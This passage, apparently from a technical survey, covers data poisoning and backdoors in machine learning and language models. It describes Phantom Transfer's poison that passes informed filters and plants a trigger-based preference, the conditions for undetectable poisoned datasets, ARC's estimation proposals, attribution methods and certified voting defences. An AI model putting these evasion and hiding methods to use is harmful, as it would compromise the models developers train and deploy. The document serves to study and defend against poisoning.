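This is consistent with the result that no efficient estimator can recognise the CIRCUIT row as poisoned. An owner who had both the original circuit f and the backdoored f\* could run them on an incoming trigger and see that their outputs differ, but the estimator in this game has S and no clean version of it. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data their test needs, and whether some attacks are provably undetectable without clean data.

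The argument showing that poisoned rows cannot be exchangeable with clean ones also leaves open whether they can be identically distributed to clean ones. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin once, writes down the result, and then alternates heads and tails. Each entry on its own is equally likely to be heads or tails, but shuffling the list would destroy the pattern. Similarly, an honest contributor would be just as likely to write each poisoned row, and the secret would lie only in how the rows fit together.

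### Poison that survives a filter told how it works

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced poisoned rows that look ordinary individually. Their attack adapts subliminal learning to the kind of data developers use to teach models to follow instructions. A teacher model, Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answers the 52,000 prompts of the public Alpaca dataset as briefly as possible, under a system prompt that tells it to love a target. The main targets were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. About 100 search patterns and three passes by a judge model then remove every row with a detectable hint of the target. In one surviving row of the pro-UK dataset, the task is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit and the answer is "59°".

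The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B as students on such rows. They then asked the students to name their favourite religion, president, leader or country, using 50 variants of the question. Students trained on equally brief answers from a teacher without the system prompt almost never named the target. Students trained on the poison often named the target in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, though GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin dataset was ineffective. The preference passed from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1, so the adversary doesn't need to know the student's starting weights. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn the same associations between turns of phrase and the targets during pretraining, but they have not identified which features are responsible.

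The eleven data-level defences tested included a control that removed 10% of rows at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after six of the eleven were applied, with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

| Treatment of the rows before training | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter with a clean version for comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
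| Outlier filter on text embeddings (Spectral Signatures) | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Judge model told the target and the exact method | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Filter model trained on labelled poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned rows, about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean data. A weak filter alone does not explain this, because the same judge caught all the poison in two older attacks. It removed rows that hinted faintly at the target, such as one in the pro-UK data that gave "Tea. Rain." as two examples of liquids, but training on the remaining rows still produced the preference.

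Even text that openly praised the target transferred the sentiment poorly. To produce this text, the researchers instead steered a teacher model's internal activations towards the target and left the output unfiltered. In most settings, the student models named the target or something close to it in fewer than 20% of their answers.

In a version with a trigger, Gemma-3 paraphrased the prompts under a pro-Reagan system prompt and wrote the answers under a pro-Catholic one. The researchers removed visible references to both and mixed 25,000 of these rows with 25,000 clean ones. All four students answered questions about religion with Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States had a weaker effect, so the students had learned to respond to a theme rather than an exact phrase. The backdoor survived both the informed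 judge and the paraphrasing. The reverse backdoor, in which Catholic phrases trigger a preference for Reagan, worked much worse.

Testing the trained model sometimes detected poisoning that filtering had missed. For models with a pro-Reagan preference and no trigger, a judge that read the answers to direct questions, such as "What's your favourite thing?", found something off in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions were much less effective against the version with a trigger.

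These results don't show that a small share of poison can do the same. Every row in the main datasets was poisoned, as were half the rows in the version with a trigger. The strength of the effect also depended on the percentage of poisoned rows, unlike in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean rows worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean rows. An adversary therefore can't count on a fixed number of poisoned rows being enough as the dataset grows.

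### Single rows and whole datasets

A filter has to classify each row, while an estimator of whether S is poisoned can combine weak evidence from all of them. The filter model trained on labelled poison sorted rows into five classes, one clean and one for each target, and was right about 30% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. If it was equally accurate for every class and spread its errors evenly, it would label 30% of pro-UK rows "UK", but also 17.5% of clean rows, making it nearly useless for deciding which rows to delete. In a dataset of 1,000 rows, however, it would apply that label about 300 times if all the rows were pro-UK and 175 times if all were clean. The count would typically vary by only about 12 by chance, so an estimator could use it to detect the poison almost every time.

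Dilution weakens this test. In a million rows, the number of "UK" labels has a standard deviation of about 380 from chance alone. Each poisoned row adds 0.125 labels on average, so 250 poisoned rows add about 31, too few to notice. Raising the count by three standard deviations would take about 9,000 poisoned rows, or 0.9% of the dataset. The test also requires a very precise rate for clean data, which again requires a reference. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking whole datasets as well as single rows, along with records of where the data came from.

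### Requirements for an undetectable poisoned dataset

The failure of eleven defences is not a proof that every efficient test fails. A cryptographic result would describe an honest way and a poisoned way of producing S, and prove that:

- no efficient test that receives S, A and r can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage;
- A is an ordinary training algorithm, such as gradient descent on a standard network with random starting weights;
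- the poison share ε is small;
- the adversary can produce triggers that make A(S; r) misbehave and have no such effect on the honestly trained model.

The first condition concerns only the data, but it also determines what can be learned from the weights. Anyone with S, A and r can compute θ, so a test that recognised backdoored weights would also recognise poisoned datasets. The estimator could also use a search for triggers as a test, by running it on S, trying the result on the model, and reporting poison if the model misbehaves. If no efficient test exists, an efficient search must succeed about as often on clean datasets as on poisoned ones, and on clean datasets it can find only accidental failures.

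The artificial CIRCUIT algorithm meets every condition except ordinary training, provided that honest contributors also submit obfuscated circuits. Phantom Transfer uses ordinary training and has a working trigger, but it lacks a small ε and a proof.

One could look for a proof among problems in which somebody hides a pattern in random data. In one of these, planted clique, the pattern is a group of points that are all connected to each other. The hardness of sparse PCA is based on this problem. Suppose each pair of 10,000 points is connected with probability ½. A group of 50 mutually connected points would almost never arise by chance, so a search with unlimited time could recognise it as planted. Counting all the connections hardly helps, because the group adds only about 600 to a total that varies by about 3,500 from chance. A group of 300 adds about 22,000, which is enough for the count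 to reveal it. Computer scientists believe the problem is hard when the group is smaller than the square root of the number of points, which is 100 here.

Gradient descent has much the same difficulty as the count when large batches and limited precision restrict it to using averages over the data. Feldman and colleagues proved in 2017 that methods restricted to averages fail on a closely related version of the problem when the group is much smaller than √n.

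The pattern is even harder to see in noisy parity data. Each row is a random string of bits, labelled with the parity of the bits at a secret set of positions, except that one label in ten is wrong. To someone who doesn't know the set, a single row looks like a random string labelled by a coin toss, so each poisoned row is identically distributed to clean data. Many rows determine the secret set, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

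Training cannot find the pattern either, because if A learned the rule, the estimator could run A on half of the rows and measure the model's accuracy on the other half. The accuracy would be about 90% for noisy parity and 50% for coin-toss labels, so A would be an efficient test. To avoid detection this way, the pattern has to affect the model only on inputs that the estimator cannot produce.

A linear model shows how difficult it is to recognise the poison. Suppose the dataset S has a million rows, each a list of 10,000 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training sets the weights to the average of the rows, which is also what one gradient step from zero would give, up to a constant factor, if every label were "yes". The adversary picks a secret unit vector v and shifts 1% of the rows in that direction.

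If the adversary shifts each of these rows by 0.4 along v, the average row moves by 0.004 in that direction. The adversary can then raise the score of any input by about 0.004 for each unit of v added to it. The estimator can't detect the shift, because the squared length of the average row is about 0.01 from chance alone and varies by 0.00014, while the poison adds only 0.000016. By a standard statistical bound, even a test with unlimited computing time has an advantage of at most about 0.06 in distinguishing poisoned data from clean data. The secret is therefore in the weights and well hidden, but it is worthless, because anyone who reads the weights can add one unit in the direction of the weights and raise the score by 0.1, 25 times as much. This works on the clean model too.

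To make v that powerful, the adversary has to shift each poisoned row by 10. Each poisoned row still has an unremarkable length, but the squared length of the average doubles, a change of about 70 standard deviations. The average then points largely along v, and the poisoned rows stand out in that direction.

In deeper networks, training may be able to use more patterns that efficient tests can't detect. Choudhary and colleagues hide their sparse direction in a deep network by editing the weights, but a poisoner would have to get gradient descent to make that edit. They surveyed earlier attacks and found no poisoning attack with a formal guarantee of evading every efficient detector. Peinemann and colleagues likewise call provably undetectable triggers for data poisoning an open challenge. Such triggers haven't been ruled out for ordinary training either, since nobody has proved that every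 pattern strong enough to steer gradient descent can be detected by some efficient test.

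## Estimators that follow the training run

A defender can examine the dataset before training or the model after it. An estimator given S, A and r can also use every step in between. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use this access to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically, without finding an input that makes it fail.

### Recording structure as it forms

In ARC's proposal, a second program runs alongside training, records each piece of structure that training adds to the weights, and turns the record into advice for an estimator. The estimator uses this advice, the finished weights, and a description of the input distribution D to estimate the probability that the catastrophe detector C reports a failure. The developers then train the model until this estimate is acceptably small.

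ARC wants the estimator to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is that the estimate must never rely on the assumption that untried inputs behave like the ones already tried. This rule guards against models that behave well on every test and badly elsewhere. In an example from ARC's 2025 post on sampling, a rough analysis of a circuit suggests an average output of 0, but the circuit returns 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ for n-bit inputs, because nothing in its analysis connects those 100 inputs with the rest. If the circuit does return 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimate can be revised once the estimator has it.

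The explanation has to come from training because a finished model may be as impossible to analyse as an obfuscated program. If the estimator's record gains each fact when the model learns it, the estimator never has to extract that fact from the weights. ARC argues that even if a model's plan to cause harm relied on chemistry that no human knows, such an estimator would have the same chemistry in its record and could take the plan into account.

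Little of this exists yet. According to the same account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure. Its best guess is that the advice should be a kind of compression, perhaps a series of short programs that reproduce the weights. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set, is completely described by the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a seed, but recovering the weights from that description takes as long as the original training.

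In the poisoning game, S, A and r together describe θ in the same way. But the poison in S may have a much shorter description that only the adversary holds, such as the key it used to compute every poisoned row.

### How somebody chose the formula

ARC's document on tail risk explains why the history of an object matters, using its model whose triggers are the inputs that satisfy a logical formula. Since "or" joins the three parts of each clause, a random assignment of true and false fails a given clause with probability 1/8. If the formula has m clauses and they are independent, a random assignment satisfies all of them with probability

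(7/8)^m.

For the formula with five variables and three clauses in the first section, (7/8)^m with m = 3 gives 0.67, and the true value is 0.625. When clauses are drawn at random, (7/8)^m is exactly the average of the true values over all possible formulas. It is therefore a sensible estimate even when it is infeasible to determine whether a particular formula has any solution.

For a formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses, the estimate is (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. There are only about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, so a random formula of this size almost never has a solution. But an adversary can pick a secret assignment and then draw random clauses, keeping only those that the assignment satisfies. The resulting formula has at least one solution, so the true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 50,000 times the estimate.

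An estimator that knows how the adversary built the formula can correct the estimate immediately. It does not need to find the secret assignment, and the correction doesn't help it to do so. (Modern solvers can handle 100 variables, but a careful adversary would use far more.)

Some kinds of selection leave traces in the formula. If one variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated, setting it to true satisfies all 20, and the estimate rises about sevenfold. The adversary's method above leaves a fainter trace, since each variable appears 4/7 of the time, instead of half, in the form that agrees with the secret assignment. A more careful adversary would balance these frequencies.

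ARC's hope depends on what selected the formula. If training selected it to have many solutions, then the information needed to select it was available to a process that used no more computation than training. An estimator that starts by treating the model as random and updates its estimate as training proceeds could use the same information. But a poisoner selects the formula before training starts and submits only the result.

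### Matching sampling

ARC's standard for a good estimator is the matching sampling principle. Let a model M with weights θ take two inputs, a context c and a random input x. To estimate the average output for a given c, one can run M on 1/ε² random values of x, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long and satisfies

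average over c of (estimate − true mean)² ≤ ε² · average over c of the variance,

provided it receives a suitable explanation of θ that is at most a constant factor longer than θ. The context prevents a trivial solution. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer, but a short explanation has no room for the answers to all possible contexts.

A second version, "train and explain", requires a way to find the explanation. A training algorithm T turns a seed s into weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation. E can take at most a constant factor longer than T. The error bound then applies on average over both s and c.

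This standard is lenient for rare events. If the model fails with probability p, the variance is about p, so an estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of p² and meets the bound whenever p is below about ε². With a budget of a million samples, an estimator could meet the standard and still miss every backdoor that affects fewer than one input in a million. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on trained networks, which have much structure it can exploit.

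The results so far mostly concern random objects. ARC reports mechanistic methods that compete with sampling for random logical formulas and for the volume that remains when many random planes cut a sphere. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for networks with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the means, covariances and higher-order cumulants (which measure departures from a bell curve) of the network's internal values, without running any inputs through the network. For networks of width n and fixed depth, it is about n times faster than sampling when the target error is small enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions.

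In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method kept its relative error below 30% for events 100 times too rare for that many samples to detect.

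These guarantees hold on average over random weights. In a trained or tampered network, the high-order cumulants that the method drops can be the largest ones. A backdoor that is triggered only when twenty conditions hold at once creates such a high-order dependence. ARC has made partial progress on two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains only the second layer. For trained and adversarially chosen networks in general, Wu and colleagues expect an estimator to need access to the training trajectory or to the adversary's selection process. In the poisoning game, the estimator has the trajectory but not the adversary's private randomness.

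### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested estimators on real language models, but the estimators didn't follow the models' training. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, and the inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. The rare event was the model outputting a particular token next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about four billion inputs of each kind, then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimators could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have counted zero.

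Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution q, under which the rare event is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of x under D, then

Pr(event under D) = average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x)] · 1(event),

where the last factor is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. An input that q makes 1,000 times more likely therefore counts for only 1/1,000. One version uses gradients to adjust the probability of each token separately. The other, based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, moves through the space of inputs by changing one token at a time, which lets it find combinations of tokens that work together.

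Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, without searching for ones that produce the target token. It fits a distribution to the internal activations or the final scores, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. The better of two versions splits each vector of final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial samples.

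The table gives the average loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, single bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
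| Extrapolation, two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling and the two-part method both beat plain sampling. Extra samples helped the two-part method only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling, so it was limited by its assumption that the two parts are independent.

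The ranking may not hold for planted triggers, because importance sampling only works if it can find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but we can estimate the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

A poisoner could exploit this by choosing a secret 512-bit input and putting only its hash in the training data. If training could somehow produce a model that misbehaves on any input with that hash, the estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ would be almost exactly right. Learning that somebody had planted the hash would hardly change the estimate, since about 2²⁵⁶ other inputs share the hash by chance. With the logical formula, knowing how the adversary made its choice at least raised the estimate by a large factor.

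### Secrets that training never computes

Under ARC's plan, an estimator may learn about the input distribution from samples, but it must not judge the model that way. The 2026 account argues that gradient descent has optimised the weights to look good to the developers, and perhaps to fool them, while the data has not been optimised this way. A footnote makes an exception for "fears of data poisoning."

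Even when a poisoner optimises the training data against the developers, one premise of following the training run still fully holds. Everything the model does comes from the training algorithm A, the data S and the seed r, so any structure in the weights formed during steps that the estimator can watch.

ARC also assumes that the process that selected a dangerous structure can be inspected and uses no more computation than training. This is true when training itself selects the structure, but a human poisoner selects it outside the training run and may use far more computation than the run does, for instance to search for rows with a particular effect.

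An estimator needs only as much information as the model contains to flag a trigger. A model that misbehaves on a trigger must somehow distinguish it from other inputs, and an estimator with the same ability could do so too. To produce a trigger, however, the estimator would have to match the poisoner's knowledge, which goes beyond what the model contains. For example, a poisoner who builds a number N from two primes knows its factors, but a model that checks inputs for those factors does not contain them.

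Even if the "train and explain" principle is true, it does not close this gap, because it does not guarantee an explainer that works from S, A and r alone. ARC intends the seed s to cover the random choices of training data as well as the starting weights. If s also includes the adversary's private coins, E receives the secret, which the estimator in the poisoning game does not. If the poisoned dataset is instead treated as a fixed part of T, the principle implies that some E exists for that T, but the code of that E might contain the secret.

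The artificial algorithm copies an obfuscated circuit out of the dataset, so a record of its training contains no information beyond the circuit itself, and the trigger stays hidden. This doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, because a change to one input in 2ⁿ is much smaller than the error the principle allows. It is unknown whether a record of ordinary gradient descent would always contain enough information to flag a trigger.

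### Tracing behaviour back to rows

Following a training run backwards is already practical for a narrower purpose, finding out which rows are responsible for something the model does. Give each row i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training, so that 1 means the row counts normally and 0 means it is absent. With the seed fixed, any measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on one test input, is a function f(w) of these weights. Removing a set R of rows changes it by approximately

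−Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the rows i in R.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes these derivatives exactly by differentiating through the whole training run, from the last step back to the first. Knowing the seed is essential because, with the seed fixed, all of the difference between two models comes from the data. Otherwise, part of it comes from chance, and a method can at best predict what an average training run would do.

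Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets of 1% of the rows, retraining, and comparing the results with the predictions. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, where earlier methods reached 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, where earlier methods did no better than chance.

Removing random examples is an easier test for an estimator than removing poison. A random 1% of the dataset contains about 1% of the poison, and losing that much rarely disables a backdoor. The estimator needs to predict the effect of removing all of the poison, which can be much larger than the derivatives predict.

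The two-number spam filter from the section on poison counts shows how wrong they can be. One poisoned email, (0, 2), raised the filter's second weight f₂ from 0 to ½, and a spam email with three rare characters then scored 0.5 instead of −1. If the poisoned email has weight w, training minimises

½f₂² + w · max(0, 1 − 2f₂).

The solution is f₂ = 2w for w up to ¼ and f₂ = ½ for any larger w. The derivative at w = 1 is therefore zero, so the formula predicts that removing the poisoned email would leave the score at 0.5, but the score would actually fall to −1. Redundant poison could cause the same problem in a large model. If 250 documents are more than enough to install a backdoor, the derivative for each of them may be close to zero.

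An estimator can avoid this error by repeating the training without the suspect rows, which gives an exact answer but requires another run. It could also compute the derivatives after giving some rows less weight, so that the poison has only partly taken effect, but this requires a rough guess at which rows to choose.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights on the data changes the derivatives only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth, although one can often find a similar routine that is. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also reports that whether attribution is valid depends on the training recipe. An owner who wants to trace behaviour later should choose A with this in mind.

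Each backward pass takes about as much compute as training and gives the derivatives for one measurement. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that reduce the compute needed when there are many measurements. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can handle any weighted sum of measurements. The methods choose a few informative sums and use the results to approximate the derivatives for each measurement. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, both outperformed other ways of using the same number of passes. An investigator with 250 suspicious outputs who only wants to know which rows promote them as a group can add up the 250 measurements and use a single pass.

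Differentiating through the training run could expose poison that no filter detects. Suppose an owner catches somebody using the patch of Souri and colleagues, which appears in none of the training pictures. Differentiating the model's response to a patched picture could point to the altered cat pictures, however normal they look. But this requires a triggered input. Without one, the owner might be able to differentiate an estimate of the failure probability instead. The estimates of Wu and colleagues are differentiable, so with a comparable estimator for trained networks, one backward pass would show which training rows had raised the estimate. This would help only if the backdoor raised the estimate in the first place.

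The same gradients help an attacker optimise poisoned rows. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* creates poisoned images using an algorithm that computes exact derivatives for models with billions of parameters over thousands of training steps. The estimator can run the same calculation for any input, but only the attacker knows which input to choose.

### The choice of inputs

Critics doubt that low-probability estimation can work even when nobody has poisoned the data. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each of these properties occurs in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If they are independent, a prompt has all three with probability (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on the people who write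 the prompts, so analyzing the weights cannot determine it.

ARC replies that an estimator has to know about such a correlation only if the model does. The meaning of "know" is unclear here, because a correlation can shape the weights without the model being able to report it, and ARC has no precise test for when that amounts to knowledge. If it means what a scheming model explicitly believes about its chances, the estimator has to extract a belief that the model is hiding. That is an older unsolved problem, and tracking distributions through the layers does not obviously help with it. The reply fails against a poisoner because the poisoner can write a prompt with all three properties at any time, regardless of what the model knows about how often they coincide.

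Long outputs raise another difficulty. One example is the probability that a chatbot, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a death threat. Countless stories would fit that description, and it isn't clear how to add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds.

Another criticism is that the distribution D may not match the inputs the deployed system receives. A test rig might supply sensor readings with three significant figures when the deployed system receives four, and an adversary who knew this could hide a trigger in the fourth figure. ARC points out that purely random bits can represent realistic inputs if a generative model converts them into, say, pictures of animals, and the estimator treats that generator as part of the model. But the generator can have the same gap. If it never produces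 a fourth figure, the trigger has a probability of zero. ARC also accepts that no estimator can be accurate for every context c and asks for accuracy only over random contexts, whereas an adversary chooses the context.

In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton describes one of two ways to widen D as randomising the details testers don't know. Testers who want to know what a model would do in 2032 cannot write convincing news from that year, but they can randomise details such as the name of the president. Some combinations may then make the model act as it would in 2032, even if the testers never see one that does. This suits triggers made of facts about the world, but for a random 128-bit password it just brings back the uniform distribution.

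The other way is to describe D by a condition, without being able to sample from it. Hilton's example is the set of inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. For the poisoned document about the factors of N, D could be the pairs of whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N. An estimator that had recorded the rule during training could compare it with this condition and report a failure probability of 1, without factoring N. But the testers need to know the rule to write down the condition. They can read the rule in the poisoned document, but they couldn't read it from an obfuscated circuit.

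## Limiting or removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner can stop a trigger from working without knowing what it is. The estimators described so far work with a fixed training algorithm A, but the owner can choose an A that limits how much a few rows can influence any answer.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe such an algorithm for classifiers:

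1. Compute a number from each row, for instance the sum of a picture's pixel values, and use its remainder after division by k to put the row into one of k parts.
2. Sort the rows within each part and train a separate model on each part, with the part's number as its seed.
3. To classify an input, run all k models on it and return the answer with the most votes. A fixed order of the answers settles ties.

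A row's part depends only on the row itself, so adding a row never moves another row to a different part. A poisoned row therefore affects only one of the k models. Even if it gives the adversary complete control of that model, it changes only one vote.

Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and on some input 700 models vote for answer A, 250 for answer B and 50 for other answers. A poisoned row can at most turn a vote for A into a vote for B, which narrows the gap of 450 by two. After 224 such rows, A still leads by 476 to 474. One more row produces a tie, which B may win. So 224 added rows cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. The general formula for this number, called the certificate, is

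⌊(votes for A − votes for B − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if B wins ties and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing row counts as two changes, because it removes a row from one part and may add one to another.

The owner doesn't need a clean dataset, because the voting models are trained on S with the poison included. Any dataset that differs from S by at most 224 added or removed rows gives the same answer, including the honest dataset if the adversary added at most 224 rows. An owner who ignores every answer with a certificate below 100 will therefore never act on an answer that 100 poisoned rows changed, but will also ignore the answers for many honest inputs on which the models disagree.

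The certificate also holds for inputs that contain a trigger, provided the trigger does not already work on a model trained without the poison (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). The owner does not need a catastrophe detector C or an input distribution D.

If the owner of the two-number spam filter splits the 10,000 clean emails and the poisoned one into 1,000 parts and trains a filter on each part, only the filter trained on the poisoned email labels the triggered spam legitimate. The other 999 still label it spam.

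Voting works equally well against the undetectable circuit f\*. If the artificial CIRCUIT algorithm is run on each part of the data, the poisoned row controls only one of the 1,000 votes. But an honest CIRCUIT row would also control only one vote, and the other 999 models would always answer "no". Any method that ignores the influence of a few poisoned rows therefore also loses information that appears in only a few honest rows.

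Knowing the seeds helps the adversary very little. It can work out which part each of its rows will enter and simulate training on that part, but the certificate is already calculated as if the adversary controlled every model trained on any of its rows.

### What the certificates cost

Each model sees only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on everything, though the vote recovers some of the lost accuracy. In this table of Levine and Feizi's results, the last column gives the largest number of added or removed rows for which the vote was correct and certified on half of the test pictures.

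| Dataset | Training rows | Parts | Accuracy of a single part's model | Accuracy of the vote | Rows tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

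Digits are easy to learn from 50 examples, so the method can split the training data into many parts. CIFAR-10 is harder, and the nine poisoned rows its certificate covers are far fewer than the 500 pictures that Souri and colleagues poisoned. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right only 44.5% of the time, compared with 92% for their classifier, so no certificate could cover half of the test pictures.

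The results are much better if the adversary can change labels but not pictures, because the model for each part can then learn from all the pictures without their labels and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and was 89.0% accurate.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by giving each row to several models in a fixed pattern. A poisoned row then spoils several votes, but there are more votes in total, and two poisoned rows often spoil some of the same votes. There may be little room for further gains. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least m clean rows to learn, no method can tolerate more than about N/m poisoned rows in a dataset of N. Splitting the data into parts of m rows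 comes within a constant factor of that limit if the most data-efficient learner available is trained on each part.

These certificates assume that one poisoned row is enough to control a model, which is often too pessimistic. If the model trained on each part needed about 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, as in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, controlling 225 votes would take 56,250 documents.

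### Certificates for language models

Voting on generated text is harder than voting on labels because two models rarely write the same long answer word for word, and changing one token changes the context for all later tokens. Most earlier certificates for text therefore covered classification. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time, and each model continues from the winning token.

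They certify two properties. An answer is stable if the poison cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if the poison cannot produce a particular harmful text. Validity can hold against more poison. Suppose that out of 500 models, 300 vote for one harmless token, 150 for another and none for a harmful one. In the worst case, 76 poisoned rows are enough to put the second harmless token ahead, but putting the harmful token ahead takes 151.

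In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on each part. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test case, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 votes. The call could still be wrong, since the models can agree on a wrong tool.

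Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although running them in parallel on enough GPUs would remove the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made running the models about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163.

Certificates were much smaller for free text. Ghitu and Wicker also split a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts and used it to train three small models. With one poisoned row, plain voting guaranteed about the first six tokens of an answer on average. With nine poisoned rows, it guaranteed the first token on only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off between the leading tokens raised this to 42% to 62%. The guarantee against a given harmful text lasted 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned row and eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned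 rows.

Actual attacks were less successful than these figures allow. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models and at most 5.7% on the vote.

All of this protects only fine-tuning. The 500 models start from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could determine all 500 votes. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The vote count is valid for any prompt, but they measured the margins on ordinary prompts, and the margins may be smaller on prompts that contain a strange trigger.

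Extending the method to pretraining would mean training much smaller models. Souly and colleagues trained their model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting those tokens into 500 parts would leave 520 million in each, which at the same ratio is enough for a model with 26 million parameters.

### The lowest error any learner can guarantee

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) determines how well any training algorithm can do against such an adversary in yes-or-no classification. The n training examples and one test input come from the same distribution. The adversary sees all of them and replaces up to a share ε of the training examples to make the learner misclassify the test input.

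If some function in the learner's class labels everything correctly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. A deterministic learner achieves this by splitting the data into about 7εn parts and voting.

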